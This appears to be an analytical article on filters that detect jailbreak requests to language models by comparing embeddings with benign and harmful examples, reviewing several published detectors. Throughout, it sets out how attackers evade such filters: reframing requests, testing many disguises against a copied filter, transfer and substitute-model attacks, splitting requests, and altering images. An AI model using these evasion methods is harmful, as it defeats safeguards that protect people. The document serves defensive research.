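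Discrete tokens therefore make the search harder but don't prevent it. The bigger difference is that researchers haven't agreed on how to decide which changes are allowed. According to Li and colleagues' survey, researchers who design attacks on text usually assume that the new version keeps the original's meaning and therefore its label. To make this more likely, they restrict replacements to lists of synonyms, require the same part of speech, or reject text to which a language model assigns a low probability. These checks can fail, and Li and colleagues warn that gradient-based attacks may produce text that people would label differently.

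The number of words edited is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while a translation can replace every word without changing the meaning. Embedding distance is also unreliable, because negating a sentence can move it closer to one with the original meaning, as in the earlier example about grant funding.

### Preserving the meaning or only the aim

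Most research on adversarial text concerns classifiers, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker who alters a positive review to change the classifier's answer must preserve its meaning, because if a human reader no longer finds the review positive, the new answer might be correct.

Someone who disguises a harmful request has no such obligation, because they only need an answer they can use. For an image x, the attacker looks for changes δ such that

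the detector accepts x + δ, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

For a request, the attacker looks for any text y such that

the filter admits y, and the model's answer to y serves the aim.

Unlike the image condition, which ties the new input to the original, the text condition doesn't mention the original request. In the lock example, the question about apprentices changes the speaker, the tone and what the person literally asks, but the answer might still help a burglar.

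An attacker's aim can survive even when the text means nothing to a human reader. Li and colleagues' survey describes an attack that turned malicious text into nonsense that translation systems still translated into bad language. The attacker can also split an aim across several requests. If each part is harmless by itself, no request has a harmful label to preserve, and a filter that judges them separately might be right to admit every one.

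Conversely, a small change in wording can change the aim. The survey discusses test examples in which a few edits change the correct label but not the model's prediction. For a safety filter, the paired questions about sniping deals and sniping a person are such examples. A rule that allowed only small edits would therefore permit some changes that alter the aim and forbid many that preserve it.

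A disguised request must still be clear enough to get a useful answer, but how clear depends on the language model rather than the filter. A more capable model may usefully answer more indirect requests, although it may also be better at detecting their harmful aim.

### Whether altered text looks unusual

Disguising a request may leave traces that a distance-based filter can detect. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, compared adversarial text with out-of-distribution text, which comes from a different source than the classifier's training data. They used classifiers for long film reviews, short film reviews and news articles. For each classifier, the out-of-distribution text came from the other two collections or from restaurant reviews. The adversarial text came from four published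 attacks that replace words with synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. These attacks replaced less than a quarter of the words.

The researchers scored each text by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class of training texts at each of the classifier's 12 layers. Out-of-distribution text stood out from the first layer onwards. Layer 2 separated it best, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the worst case. Adversarial text began to stand out only around layer 10. In the last layer, the AUROC was at least 0.8 for two of the attacks and at least 0.7 for a third, BAE.

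Chiang and Lee built a two-stage detector from these findings. It removes out-of-distribution text using layer 2, then looks for adversarial text among the rest by checking whether the classifier's confidence is low. AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for the first stage and from 0.75 to 0.98 for the second. They measured the second stage assuming the first had caught all the out-of-distribution text.

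Adversarial text probably shows up late, near the output where the classifier forms its answer, because the attacks used synonyms selected to change that answer. The synonyms weren't selected to reduce the Mahalanobis distance. An attacker facing a distance-based filter would choose words that lower the distance, so there would be no reason to expect the altered text to stand out by that measure.

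The image results support this caution, since they show that an attack on one part of a system doesn't necessarily make the input look unusual to another. Chen and colleagues also tested images altered to fool a classifier, with the detectors set to flag 5% of unaltered familiar images. The detectors flagged 4% to 13% of the altered images on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% to 8% on CIFAR-100.

Synonym swaps are also a poor model of reframing, which can change a request's topic, length and style. In Chiang and Lee's terms, a reframed request may look more like out-of-distribution text than adversarial text. That helps explain why benign-only filters caught many elaborate jailbreaks. But an attacker can choose a framing that is common in the reference set.

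A simple calculation using the earlier distinction between a text's background features and its semantic features, or substance, shows how much this choice can matter. One version of a simulation in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* has 40 semantic features and 160 background features. Suppose that all 200 are independent among benign requests, with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of their squares. For benign requests it averages 200, with 40 from semantic features and 160 from background ones, and about 5% of benign requests exceed 234.

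| Request | Semantic part | Background part | Squared distance | Decision at 234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average benign request | 40 | 160 | 200 | admit |
| Plain harmful request | 100 | 160 | 260 | block |
| Same aim with a more typical background | 100 | 100 | 200 | admit |

The disguise leaves the semantic features unchanged and lowers the total distance by using a very ordinary background. The request is then exactly as far from the mean as an average benign request, so a test for the typical shell, which also rejects requests that are too close to the mean, would accept it. Real features are not independent and don't divide neatly into semantic and background features, and some aims may have no suitable framing.

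The same paper gives some evidence that this weakness is realistic for filters that measure how common a text is. It compared a language model's estimate of a text's probability with a classifier's confidence. When mainly the background changed, from short film reviews in training to reviews of local businesses, the probability estimate separated the two with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.58 for the classifier's confidence. When the change was a new category of news, the probability estimate reached only 0.60 and the classifier's confidence 0.79. The paper also found that repetition can make the probability estimate misleading, because repeating words makes a text much more predictable.

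### How far a score can move

For images, the budget makes it possible to limit how much an attack can change a filter's score. The argument begins with the k-nearest-neighbour distance s. Suppose an attack moves an embedding from u to v. There are k reference examples within a distance s(u) of u. By the triangle inequality, all of them are within s(u) + ‖u − v‖ of v, so s(v) can't be larger than that. The same reasoning from v to u gives

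|s(u) − s(v)| ≤ ‖u − v‖.

The score therefore changes by no more than the embedding moves.

The other part of the argument concerns the encoder φ. It has Lipschitz constant L if changing every input value by at most ε never moves the embedding by more than Lε. For an image x and changes δ within the budget,

|s(φ(x + δ)) − s(φ(x))| ≤ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ Lε.

If a harmful image scores above the threshold by more than Lε, no attack within the budget, known or unknown, can get it past the filter.

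In the unit-circle example, the plain harmful request scored 1.00 and the threshold was 0.35, so its margin was 0.65. If it had been an image with a budget of 1/255, the filter would certainly have blocked every altered version for any L below 0.65 × 255, or about 166. An encoder can exceed this limit on large images because L adds up the effects of thousands of values changing together. Suppose an encoder never magnifies a change, so two embeddings are never farther apart than the straight-line distance between their images. Changing all the values by 1/255 gives a straight-line distance of 0.22 for an image with 3,072 values, which is well inside the margin. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the distance is 1.52, so the guarantee would fail even with this encoder.

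Ordinary training doesn't keep L small, and Chen and colleagues' attacks show that tiny changes can change a score by a large amount. The guarantee is also weaker for Mahalanobis distance, which can change by up to ‖u − v‖/√λ, where λ is the smallest variance of benign embeddings in any direction. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, λ is 0.1, so moving an embedding can change the score by up to 3.2 times the distance moved. The scaling that makes unusual combinations stand out also lets an attacker change the score more with a small movement. T3's precision statistic has no such limit, because it jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of a ball.

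The inequality |s(u) − s(v)| ≤ ‖u − v‖ still holds for text, but no budget limits how far a disguise can move the embedding, as long as the answer remains useful. In the unit-circle example, the disguise moved the request from 90 to 25 degrees, a distance of 2 sin(32.5°) = 1.075. This is well over the margin of 0.65, and the score fell by 0.91.

A defender could set a budget for text, such as at most three changed words. In principle, changing one word could move an embedding anywhere on the circle, so the general limit on how far each change moves it would be 2, the largest distance possible. A defender might be able to prove a much smaller limit for a particular encoder, but the proof would only cover attackers who change at most three words, and an attacker could rewrite the whole request.

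### Which lessons from images apply to text

Attackers can optimise against a known text filter just as they do against a known image detector, and they don't need gradients to do it. An attacker with a copy of the filter can use a language model to write many disguised versions of a request, then run them through the filter and send only those that pass. If one disguise in twenty passes the filter and gets a useful answer, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 has a 92% chance that at least one works. Li and colleagues reported in a 2023 survey that attacks rarely used paraphrases because accurate ones were hard to generate, but language models have since made that much easier.

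Attacks can also transfer, meaning an input made to fool one model often fools another, so an attacker may not need an exact copy of the filter. Papernot and colleagues trained five nearest-neighbour classifiers on separate sets of 10,000 images of digits, then tested attacks made for one on the other four. Some attacks transferred, though less readily than between logistic regression models, where more than 94% did. Keeping the reference set secret may therefore offer some protection. T3 used public encoders and mostly public collections of benign prompts, so an attacker could build a close copy of the version in the paper.

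How well an attack transfers can depend heavily on the models involved. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) tested UnivFD, a detector of computer-generated images, with attacks made for other detectors. On one test set, attacks made for a detector called DRCT-CLIP lowered UnivFD's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.16, while attacks made for two others lowered it only to about 0.76. UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP both build on CLIP, a public encoder for images and text, which may explain the difference. A request filter that uses a popular encoder could be vulnerable in the same way. According to the survey, text attacks can transfer between different model designs and datasets, and even between tasks when the data are similar enough.

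An attacker without a copy of the filter can build a substitute from its decisions. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 images of digits, had the target classifier label them, and generated more images for it to label. Neural networks trained on these labels matched a nearest-neighbour classifier on 82% to 86% of test digits. With 800 queries, attacks made on a substitute fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96% of the time and one hosted by Google 89% of the time. These attacks used a large perturbation budget for digits, 0.3, so the rates don't carry over to text. But the method needs only the target's decisions, which a filter reveals when it visibly refuses requests.

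Defences that depend on small changes to the input are much harder to apply to text than to images. Adversarial training with images searches the space around each example for its most damaging version. With text, the defender first has to decide which versions to include, and training on misspellings may do little against a request disguised by a cover story. ROSS adds slight noise to every pixel, which has no equivalent in text. Robustness figures from image tests are therefore a poor guide to how a filter would handle a new framing.

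### When a request includes an image

When a model accepts both images and text, attackers can choose any framing for the text and also use gradients to adjust the image's pixels. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values to adjust, compared with perhaps 20 tokens in a short question.

In image classification, a small pixel budget ensures that an altered picture of a mailbox still shows a mailbox. In a request to a chat model, the attacker may use the image only to influence the filter, so it doesn't need to show anything in particular. The attacker could put the harmful request in the text and choose an image that moves the combined embedding towards the benign examples. A limit of 1/255 per pixel wouldn't describe this attack, because there is no original image to preserve.

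The attacker could also write the request into the image, as FigStep does. A text-only filter would then receive a harmless question about a picture. A filter that checks both text and image would have to recognise the written instruction even after the attacker has altered the pixels around it.

The attacker still needs a useful answer, so the image can't confuse the model too much. Confusion is easiest to avoid when the filter uses a separate encoder, because the attacker can look for pixel changes that affect the encoder strongly and the model very little. When the filter reads the model's own hidden layers, a change that hides the request from the filter may also affect how the model understands it. That could make the attack harder, but the high AUROCs for LLaVA's hidden layer don't show whether it does, because they came from fixed collections of attacks that nobody had optimised against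 those filters.

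## Does comparing requests with known harmful examples help?

Storing harmful examples alongside benign ones helps a filter avoid blocking harmless requests that are merely unfamiliar, though it still blocks some. The filter can compare a request's distance from each set, so a request far from the benign examples still passes if it is even farther from the harmful ones. However, the filter then depends on which attacks its developers have collected.

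With the k-nearest-neighbour distance, the contrastive score of a request x is

s(x) = ‖x − b₍ₖ₎‖ − ‖x − h₍ₖ₎‖,

where b₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest benign example and h₍ₖ₎ the k-th closest harmful one. A positive score means that the request is closer to the harmful examples.

### The circle example with harmful examples

In the unit-circle example, the benign examples were at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, and k was 2. Suppose the filter also stores two plainly worded harmful requests, at 85 and 100 degrees, and blocks any request that scores above zero. The last column shows the results after the developer adds two disguised harmful requests, at 24 and 27 degrees.

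| Request | Angle | Score with plain harmful examples | Score with disguised ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 90° | +0.83 | +0.83 |
| Disguised harmful request | 25° | −1.13 | +0.05 |
| Harmless, unfamiliar request | −60° | −0.82 | −0.23 |
| Harmless request similar to the disguised one | 22° | −1.12 | +0.05 |
| Harmless request, unfamiliar in another way | 170° | +0.53 | +0.53 |

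Adding the two plain harmful examples is enough for the filter to accept the unfamiliar request at −60 degrees, which the benign-only filter rated the most suspicious. That request is 1.15 from its second-nearest benign example but 1.97 from its second-nearest harmful one. The disguised request still passes easily because it is close to benign examples and far from both harmful ones.

With this score, the filter still blocks some unfamiliar requests. It blocks the one at 170 degrees, which is far from all the examples but slightly closer to the harmful ones than to the harmless ones. Whether such a request passes depends on which class happens to lie in its direction.

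Adding the disguised examples catches the disguised request but also blocks the harmless one at 22 degrees. If the filter scores its own benign examples against the other examples, those at 20, 30 and 40 degrees now also exceed zero. Raising the threshold slightly doesn't help, since all these scores are between 0.05 and 0.07.

Adding more harmless examples near the disguised attacks would help. With harmless examples at 21 and 23 degrees, the harmless request at 22 degrees falls to −0.07, while the disguised request stays above zero at +0.03. The developer therefore has to collect both attacks and harmless requests that resemble them.

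### Two detectors that read hidden layers

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* builds two detectors on this idea for models that accept images and text. K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) uses nearest neighbours, and Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) uses Mahalanobis distance. Both start by choosing a hidden layer of the protected model.

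To choose the layer, the researchers ran the 100 SGXSTest pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the model. At each layer, they measured the width of the gap that a straight boundary leaves between the two groups, how tightly each group clusters, and the distance between the groups' centres divided by the typical distance within a group. The combined measure correlated above 0.8 with how well the detectors later performed at each layer. For LLaVA, it selected layers 14 to 16 of 32. Unpaired prompts from ordinary collections gave layers 16 to 20, so an operator without matched pairs could still find a reasonable layer.

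The embedding is the vector at the last token, just before the model replies. When the researchers averaged the vectors over all tokens, AUROC fell from about 0.98 to 0.73. They argue that the signal is strongest where the model decides whether to comply. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that this signal may mostly be the model's upcoming refusal, and the embedding experiments include no separate results for attacks that the model would answer.

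Next, a small neural network compresses the 4,096 numbers in each vector to 256. Its training penalty is

α [Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ + Σ max(0, m − ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖)] + β max(0, M − ‖μ_b − μ_h‖).

The first sum pulls together compressed vectors from the same dataset. The second pushes vectors from different datasets apart until they are a distance m from each other. The last term pushes the benign average μ_b and the harmful average μ_h apart in the same way, up to a distance M. β is five times α. Compression raised AUROC by 2 to 4 points on LLaVA and by 8 to 14 points on another model, InternVL3.

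KCD then scales each vector to length 1 and applies the contrastive score above with k = 50. MCD fits a separate mean and covariance matrix to each training dataset. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest benign dataset minus the distance to the nearest harmful one. Using several means avoids the earlier problem of a single mean falling in the empty space between clusters. Some datasets have fewer than 256 examples, too few to invert their covariance matrices, so MCD blends those matrices with a multiple of the identity matrix.

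The researchers present both scores as approximations of the likelihood ratio, but KCD's is loose because the ratio of the two densities depends on the ratio of the two distances, and KCD uses their difference. In the circle example with all four harmful examples, the disguised request is 2.5 times as far from its second benign neighbour as from its second harmful one. For the harmless request at 170 degrees, the ratio is 1.4. The ratio makes the disguised request more suspicious, while the difference gives the harmless one a score ten times as high. Taking the difference exaggerates, in either direction, the scores of requests that are far from all the examples.

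### The mixed test

The researchers trained the detectors on 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful inputs. The harmful ones included direct commands from AdvBench, jailbreak prompts that had circulated online and two types of attack from JailbreakV-28K. The test used 1,000 benign and 900 harmful inputs, nearly all from other collections. Its only inputs from JailbreakV-28K were 150 attacks of a third type, FigStep, which the researchers had kept out of training.

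They also made a contrastive version of JailDAM, the benign-only detector that blocked many medical questions. It adds a second autoencoder trained on harmful inputs, and its score is the first autoencoder's reconstruction error minus the second's. The figures for KCD and MCD are averages over 20 training runs.

| Detector | Source of embeddings | Harmful examples | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
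|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | CLIP | no | 0.789 | 71% | 27% |
| JailDAM, contrastive | CLIP | yes | 0.915 | 93% | 24% |
| KCD | LLaVA, layer 16 | yes | 0.977 | 94% | 10% |
| MCD | LLaVA, layer 16 | yes | 0.986 | 97% | 15% |
| KCD | Qwen2.5-VL, layer 21 | yes | 0.963 | 96% | 18% |
| MCD | Qwen2.5-VL, layer 21 | yes | 0.977 | 98% | 25% |

The clearest evidence that harmful examples help comes from comparing the two versions of JailDAM, because both use the same encoder and the same kind of network. AUROC rose by nearly 13 points. At the thresholds the researchers used, however, the filter detected more harmful requests but its false-alarm rate barely changed.

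KCD and MCD did better still. Access to the protected model's hidden layers seems helpful but not necessary. The researchers conclude that access to the model's internals is essential, citing a simple classifier that scored only 0.62 with embeddings from FLAVA, a separate encoder. But contrastive JailDAM reached 0.915 with CLIP, which is also separate from the protected model.

The paper gives no separate result for the held-out FigStep attacks, which made up 150 of the 900 harmful inputs, but the overall figures set a lower limit on how many were caught. MCD on LLaVA missed about 25 harmful inputs, so even if every miss was a FigStep attack, it caught about 125 of the 150. For KCD, the lower limit is 97. Both detectors therefore generalised to at least one type of attack they hadn't seen.

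KCD's results are weaker on false alarms. If one request in a thousand were harmful, then at KCD's rates on LLaVA, only about one in 108 blocked requests would be harmful. That is still poor, though better than the original JailDAM's one in 400. KCD's false-alarm rate also varied widely between training runs, averaging 10% but falling to 1.7% in the best run. The researchers attribute this instability to the compression network, which has over a million parameters but was trained on only 2,000 examples.

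They set each threshold on held-out data from the training collections, but the benign test inputs came from elsewhere. A high false-alarm rate alongside an AUROC near 0.98 suggests that benign inputs' scores shifted when the source changed. The researchers reply that an operator could choose a threshold with fewer than 1% false alarms and that the high AUROC shows detection would stay high, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that. If 1% of benign inputs scored above every harmful one, AUROC could still be 0.99, yet the filter would catch nothing at a false-alarm rate below 1%.

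### When a few examples are enough

The same detectors failed on a more ordinary-looking kind of attack. Conversations in SafeMTData begin with innocent requests and gradually approach a harmful aim. The researchers added between 0 and 50 of these conversations to the training data and tested the detectors on 100 others. Accuracy rose from 11.2% with none added to nearly perfect with 5 to 10, and performance on the original test data held up.

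The failure fits the circle example, since the attacks lay close to benign requests rather than to the stored harmful examples. The researchers attribute the quick recovery to the conversations varying in only a few directions after compression, which lets a handful of examples describe them well. Their formula for the number of examples needed gives 44 times an unknown constant, which is compatible with 5 but doesn't predict it.

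KCD's scoring rule alone can't explain the recovery. With k = 50, if the developer has added only five harmful examples, at least 45 of a conversation's 50 nearest harmful examples must be old ones. The recovery probably came from the compression network, which can learn from a few examples to move all such conversations towards the harmful class. The network might detect their intent or only their form, and the experiment doesn't show which, because the researchers describe no harmless conversations built in the same way.

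### Prototypes in place of stored examples

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, included such conversations in tests of a related filter, JDPI. It stores a few prototypes, the centres of clusters of examples, instead of the examples themselves. JDPI first fine-tunes the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 on pairs of prompts, so that two harmful or two benign prompts become more similar than one of each. It then divides each class into 4 to 12 clusters and computes the cosine distance from a new prompt to the nearest harmful prototype, d_h, and to the nearest benign one, d_b. The score is

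p = exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)].

Dividing the top and bottom of the JDPI formula by exp(−d_h/T) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_b − d_h)/T)). JDPI therefore ranks prompts by the contrastive score d_b − d_h, and the constant T only changes how spread out the JDPI scores are.

JDPI worked well on familiar data. The WildJailbreak test set contains only prompts written like jailbreaks, about half of them harmless. JDPI missed 4.7% of the harmful prompts and blocked 4.9% of the harmless ones, which is good evidence that comparing two classes can separate intent from form. Achieving this took about 12,000 labelled prompts from the same collection, including those used to set the threshold. Fine-tuning the encoder raised accuracy from 79% to 95%.

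Performance fell sharply when Qiu and Li trained the filter on one of four collections and tested it on another. Across the 12 possible combinations, accuracy averaged 72% and AUROC averaged 0.77. The filter missed 26% of harmful inputs and blocked 33% of harmless ones. These averages are somewhat favourable because two of the collections share some prompts. Without the two combinations that pair them, accuracy averages 68%. Some of the loss occurs because one collection labels question-and-answer pairs instead of requests. A linear classifier using the same embeddings did slightly worse on average, so the poor transfer isn't specific to prototypes.

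The conversations came from a fourth collection, TomGibbs, whose attacks replace harmful words according to a code and spread their instructions over several turns. The collection also contains ordinary conversations and harmless ones that use harmful vocabulary. JDPI scored each conversation after every turn, using all the user's messages so far, and counted the conversation as blocked if any score passed the threshold.

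| Conversations | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 96% |
| Harmless, with harmful vocabulary | 45% |
| Harmless, ordinary | 0% |

JDPI only partly distinguishes these harmless lookalikes from attacks, even though it was trained on examples of both. The result also depends heavily on how long the encoder is trained. After the first phase of fine-tuning, the filter blocked every conversation in the test, including the harmless ones.

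### Leaving out whole types of jailbreak

Removing one type of jailbreak from the training data and then testing on that type shows more directly how much a filter depends on collected attacks. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 1,500 jailbreaks and 13,700 ordinary prompts. It used a fine-tuned BERT, a small language model trained here as a classifier, so the results apply only indirectly to filters that measure how close a request is to known harmful examples.

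| Type left out of training | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 0.99 | 4% |
| Acting as a superior model | 1.00 | 0% |
| "Sudo mode" (claiming administrator access) | 1.00 | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 0.99 | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | 0.99 | 8% |

These results are much better than JDPI's on unfamiliar collections, probably because the unseen types were fairly similar to the ones in training. Three of the five types belong to the same family, so whenever one of them was removed from training, two close relatives remained. The most distinctive type, which gives the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, had the highest miss rate. Hawkins and colleagues also found that words such as "OpenAI", "ethics" and "guidelines" were common in the jailbreak prompts overall, and a classifier could use these words to detect a jailbreak without having been trained on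 the specific tactic.

The experiment may have been easier still for two reasons. First, another classifier assigned most of the type labels, with an accuracy only somewhat above 80%, so some examples of the "unseen" type may have remained in training. Second, the negative examples were ordinary prompts, so a classifier could do well by detecting the style of a jailbreak, and the test wouldn't show how often it blocked harmless role-play.

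The same study gives another reason to adapt the embedding. A linear classifier using BERT's original vectors missed 19% of jailbreaks of familiar types. Fine-tuning BERT itself reduced the miss rate to 1.7%, and JDPI improved in the same way. Adding harmful examples to an off-the-shelf encoder's reference set may therefore capture only part of the possible benefit.

### Adding new attacks as they appear

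Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers learn quickly from new attacks as an alternative to building a filter that withstands them all. They took one or a few successful examples of each of six attack strategies and had a language model write 1,000 variations per strategy with other harmful aims. They then used these variations and benign requests to update several kinds of defence.

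The best defence was a fine-tuned safety classifier. With one observed example per strategy, it reduced the share of successful attacks more than 240-fold. On variants that the developers hadn't seen, such as Morse code when the training data contained a different cipher, the reduction was more than 15-fold. A linear classifier on prompt embeddings, the method closest to a similarity-based filter, lost more of its effectiveness on unseen variants than the fine-tuned classifier did. Another defence used similarity only to retrieve the five most similar known attacks, then gave them to a language model as examples for judging the request. This worked better on variants, perhaps because the model could reason about what the examples had in common.

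In practice, finding successful attacks is a large part of the work, but Peng and colleagues assumed that someone would recognise them afterwards. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used to find them since April 2026. The filter is a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters. When staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the company retrains the classifier.

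The harmless half serves the same purpose as the extra benign examples at 21 and 23 degrees. For a new subject, such as gambling, it consists of legitimate questions on that subject. For a new form, such as role-play, it includes harmless requests rewritten in that form. The original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After training on both harmful and harmless examples, it caught 98% of the harmful prompts and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones.

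The company reports that the system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. Handling each of the six threats it describes in detail took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by its earlier manual process. These are the developers' own figures, mostly on test data from their own traffic. Three of the six threats were jailbreak techniques, and the classifier also did well on independently reproduced versions of them.

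Across successive versions, the filter improved little on threats it had not yet been trained on. On requests disguised with mathematical symbols, the original classifier had an F1 score of 58 out of 100. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of blocks that are correct. Five rounds of training on other threats raised the score only to 69. The sixth round, which targeted this disguise, raised it to 97.

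Ming and colleagues use nearest-neighbour distance only to look for threats they have missed. The system measures the average cosine distance from each conversation to its ten nearest training examples, harmful or benign, and clusters the conversations above the 99th percentile. Staff examine each cluster of at least 30 conversations and decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise. The system sends unfamiliar conversations for review instead of refusing them, so a hospital's medical questions would take up some staff time but wouldn't be blocked.

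This search can still miss harmful requests that resemble ordinary ones. In the company's tests, AdaptiveGuard, a rival system that updates itself only when it detects out-of-distribution inputs, never updated in response to two new categories of misinformation because they didn't look unusual. Ming and colleagues expect their search to do better on such categories because it compares meaning, but they don't report how many of the 15 threats the search found. They say that unaddressed categories are found mainly through customers. A harmful request that looks ordinary and prompts no complaint may therefore never be added to the set of harmful examples.

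## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts to the filter?

An attacker who adapts picks harmful requests whose vectors resemble those of benign requests. The more alike harmful and benign requests are in the form the filter receives, the better this can work. That similarity limits how well any filter can separate them, whatever rule it uses.

### The limit on any filter

A filter divides all possible vectors into those it blocks and those it admits. Let B be the blocked set, P the distribution of vectors for harmful requests and Q the distribution for benign ones. The detection rate is then P(B) and the false-alarm rate is Q(B). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any set can produce:

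TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Since B is one of those sets,

detection rate − false-alarm rate = P(B) − Q(B) ≤ TV(P, Q).

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of harmful and harmless requests is 0.2, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate catches at most 21% of harmful requests. Its AUROC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.68 here. A better scoring rule or a larger reference set can bring a filter closer to these limits but not past them.

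In the earlier example with four kinds of request, attackers can lower the limit by learning to present most of their requests as everyday tasks.

| Kind of request | Share of benign requests | Share of harmful requests, before | Share of harmful requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 90% | 5% | 70% |
| Short how-to questions | 8% | 60% | 24% |
| Role-play prompts | 1.5% | 34.5% | 5.5% |
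| Specialist questions | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The total variation distance is the sum of the amounts by which the harmful share exceeds the benign share. It falls from 0.85 (52 + 33 = 85 percentage points) before the change to 0.20 (16 + 4 = 20 points) afterwards.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the limit allows up to 21% detection, but the best possible filter catches only 3.7% of harmful requests, by blocking two thirds of the role-play prompts. To reach the full 20-point gap between detection and false alarms, it would have to block every role-play prompt and every how-to question. It would then catch 29.5% of harmful requests, with a 9.5% false-alarm rate.

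An embedding adds no information about whether a request is harmful, and it may lose some. A filter that reads the text could compute the vectors itself, so it can make every distinction that a filter on the vectors can make, and possibly others. If an encoder gave the question about sniping deals and the question about sniping a person the same vector, no filter on that embedding could separate them, although any reader could. A filter may therefore miss a harmful request because of the embedding, even when the text is clear. But some requests are ambiguous even as text. A chemistry student and a poisoner may type the same question, and no filter that receives only the question can tell them apart.

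Test results give only a lower bound on the distance. KCD, the contrastive nearest-neighbour detector, caught 94% of harmful inputs with a 10% false-alarm rate on LLaVA, so the two groups of inputs in that test were at least about 0.84 apart. A poor result doesn't show that the distance is small, because another filter on the same vectors might do better. A large distance on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't protect against an attacker who can change P.

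### Following a prompt through the layers

Giving the filter access to more of the model's hidden layers can raise the limit. The extra layers can't reduce the total variation distance, because the filter could always ignore them.

Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) gave early evidence, in *EEG-Defender*, that some layers of a model are more useful than others for detecting harmful prompts. They compared successful jailbreaks with plainly harmful and benign prompts at every layer of two small open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The jailbreaks resembled the harmful prompts in the early layers and became more like the benign ones in later layers. Single-layer classifiers recognised more than 80% of the harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse when applied to layers up to about the twelfth of 32, and did worse on later layers.

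EEG-Defender turns this into a filter. At each early and middle layer, it checks whether the prompt is closer to the average harmful vector or the average benign one, and it refuses the request if the prompt is closer to the harmful average in enough layers. Zhao and colleagues report that it cut the success of existing jailbreaks by about 85%, compared with about 50% for earlier defences. Those jailbreaks targeted the model's refusal, which forms in the later layers. The attackers had no reason to disguise their prompts' vectors in the early layers, but an attacker who knew about the filter would.

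*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a filter that tracks a prompt through all the model's layers. The filter, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), stores 800 benign and 800 plainly harmful prompts, but no jailbreaks. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all benign, and 15.5 if the ten nearest are all harmful and the next ten are all benign.

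The result is one number per layer. MTK uses an isolation forest, trained only on benign prompts, to learn which sequences of these numbers are normal. An isolation forest is an anomaly detector that measures how few random splits of the data it takes to separate one point from the rest. Benign prompts usually have benign neighbours at every layer, while jailbreaks tend to move between harmful and benign neighbours, which makes their sequences unusual.

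MTK's average AUROC across ten kinds of fixed jailbreak was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four open models. Zhang and colleagues found that detection worked best with all the layers, and that the deeper half did better than the shallower half. The second result fits poorly with EEG-Defender's focus on early layers.

### How strong was the test of MTK?

The researchers then gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector. The attacker optimised each prompt to get a harmful answer and avoid detection. The researchers used the same approach against four earlier detectors, all of which read the model's hidden layers or gradients. The table shows results on Llama 2 with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms.

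| Detector | Detection rate, fixed attack | Detection rate, adaptive attack | Adaptive attacks that passed and got a harmful answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% |

On Vicuna, MTK caught 85% of the adaptive attacks. The four earlier detectors caught none, so the adaptive attack was a strong one.

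It is less clear that the attack was strong enough to break MTK. Ranks change in jumps, so the researchers had the attacker target smooth substitutes instead. They tried three versions of the attack at nine settings each. In one version, MTK caught every attempt, and giving evasion more weight almost always reduced the attacker's success at getting harmful answers to zero. In the version chosen for the table, detection varied between 71% and 95%, with no clear trend as the weight on evasion rose. If the attack were making progress against the filter, detection should have fallen as that weight rose.

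The sample also seems to have been small. The paper describes a test set of 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks, but in two of the three versions, 17 of the 18 detection rates match multiples of 1/21 after rounding. That would be an odd coincidence unless most settings used about 21 attacks. If the 76% in the table means 16 of 21, the data are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 53% to 92%.

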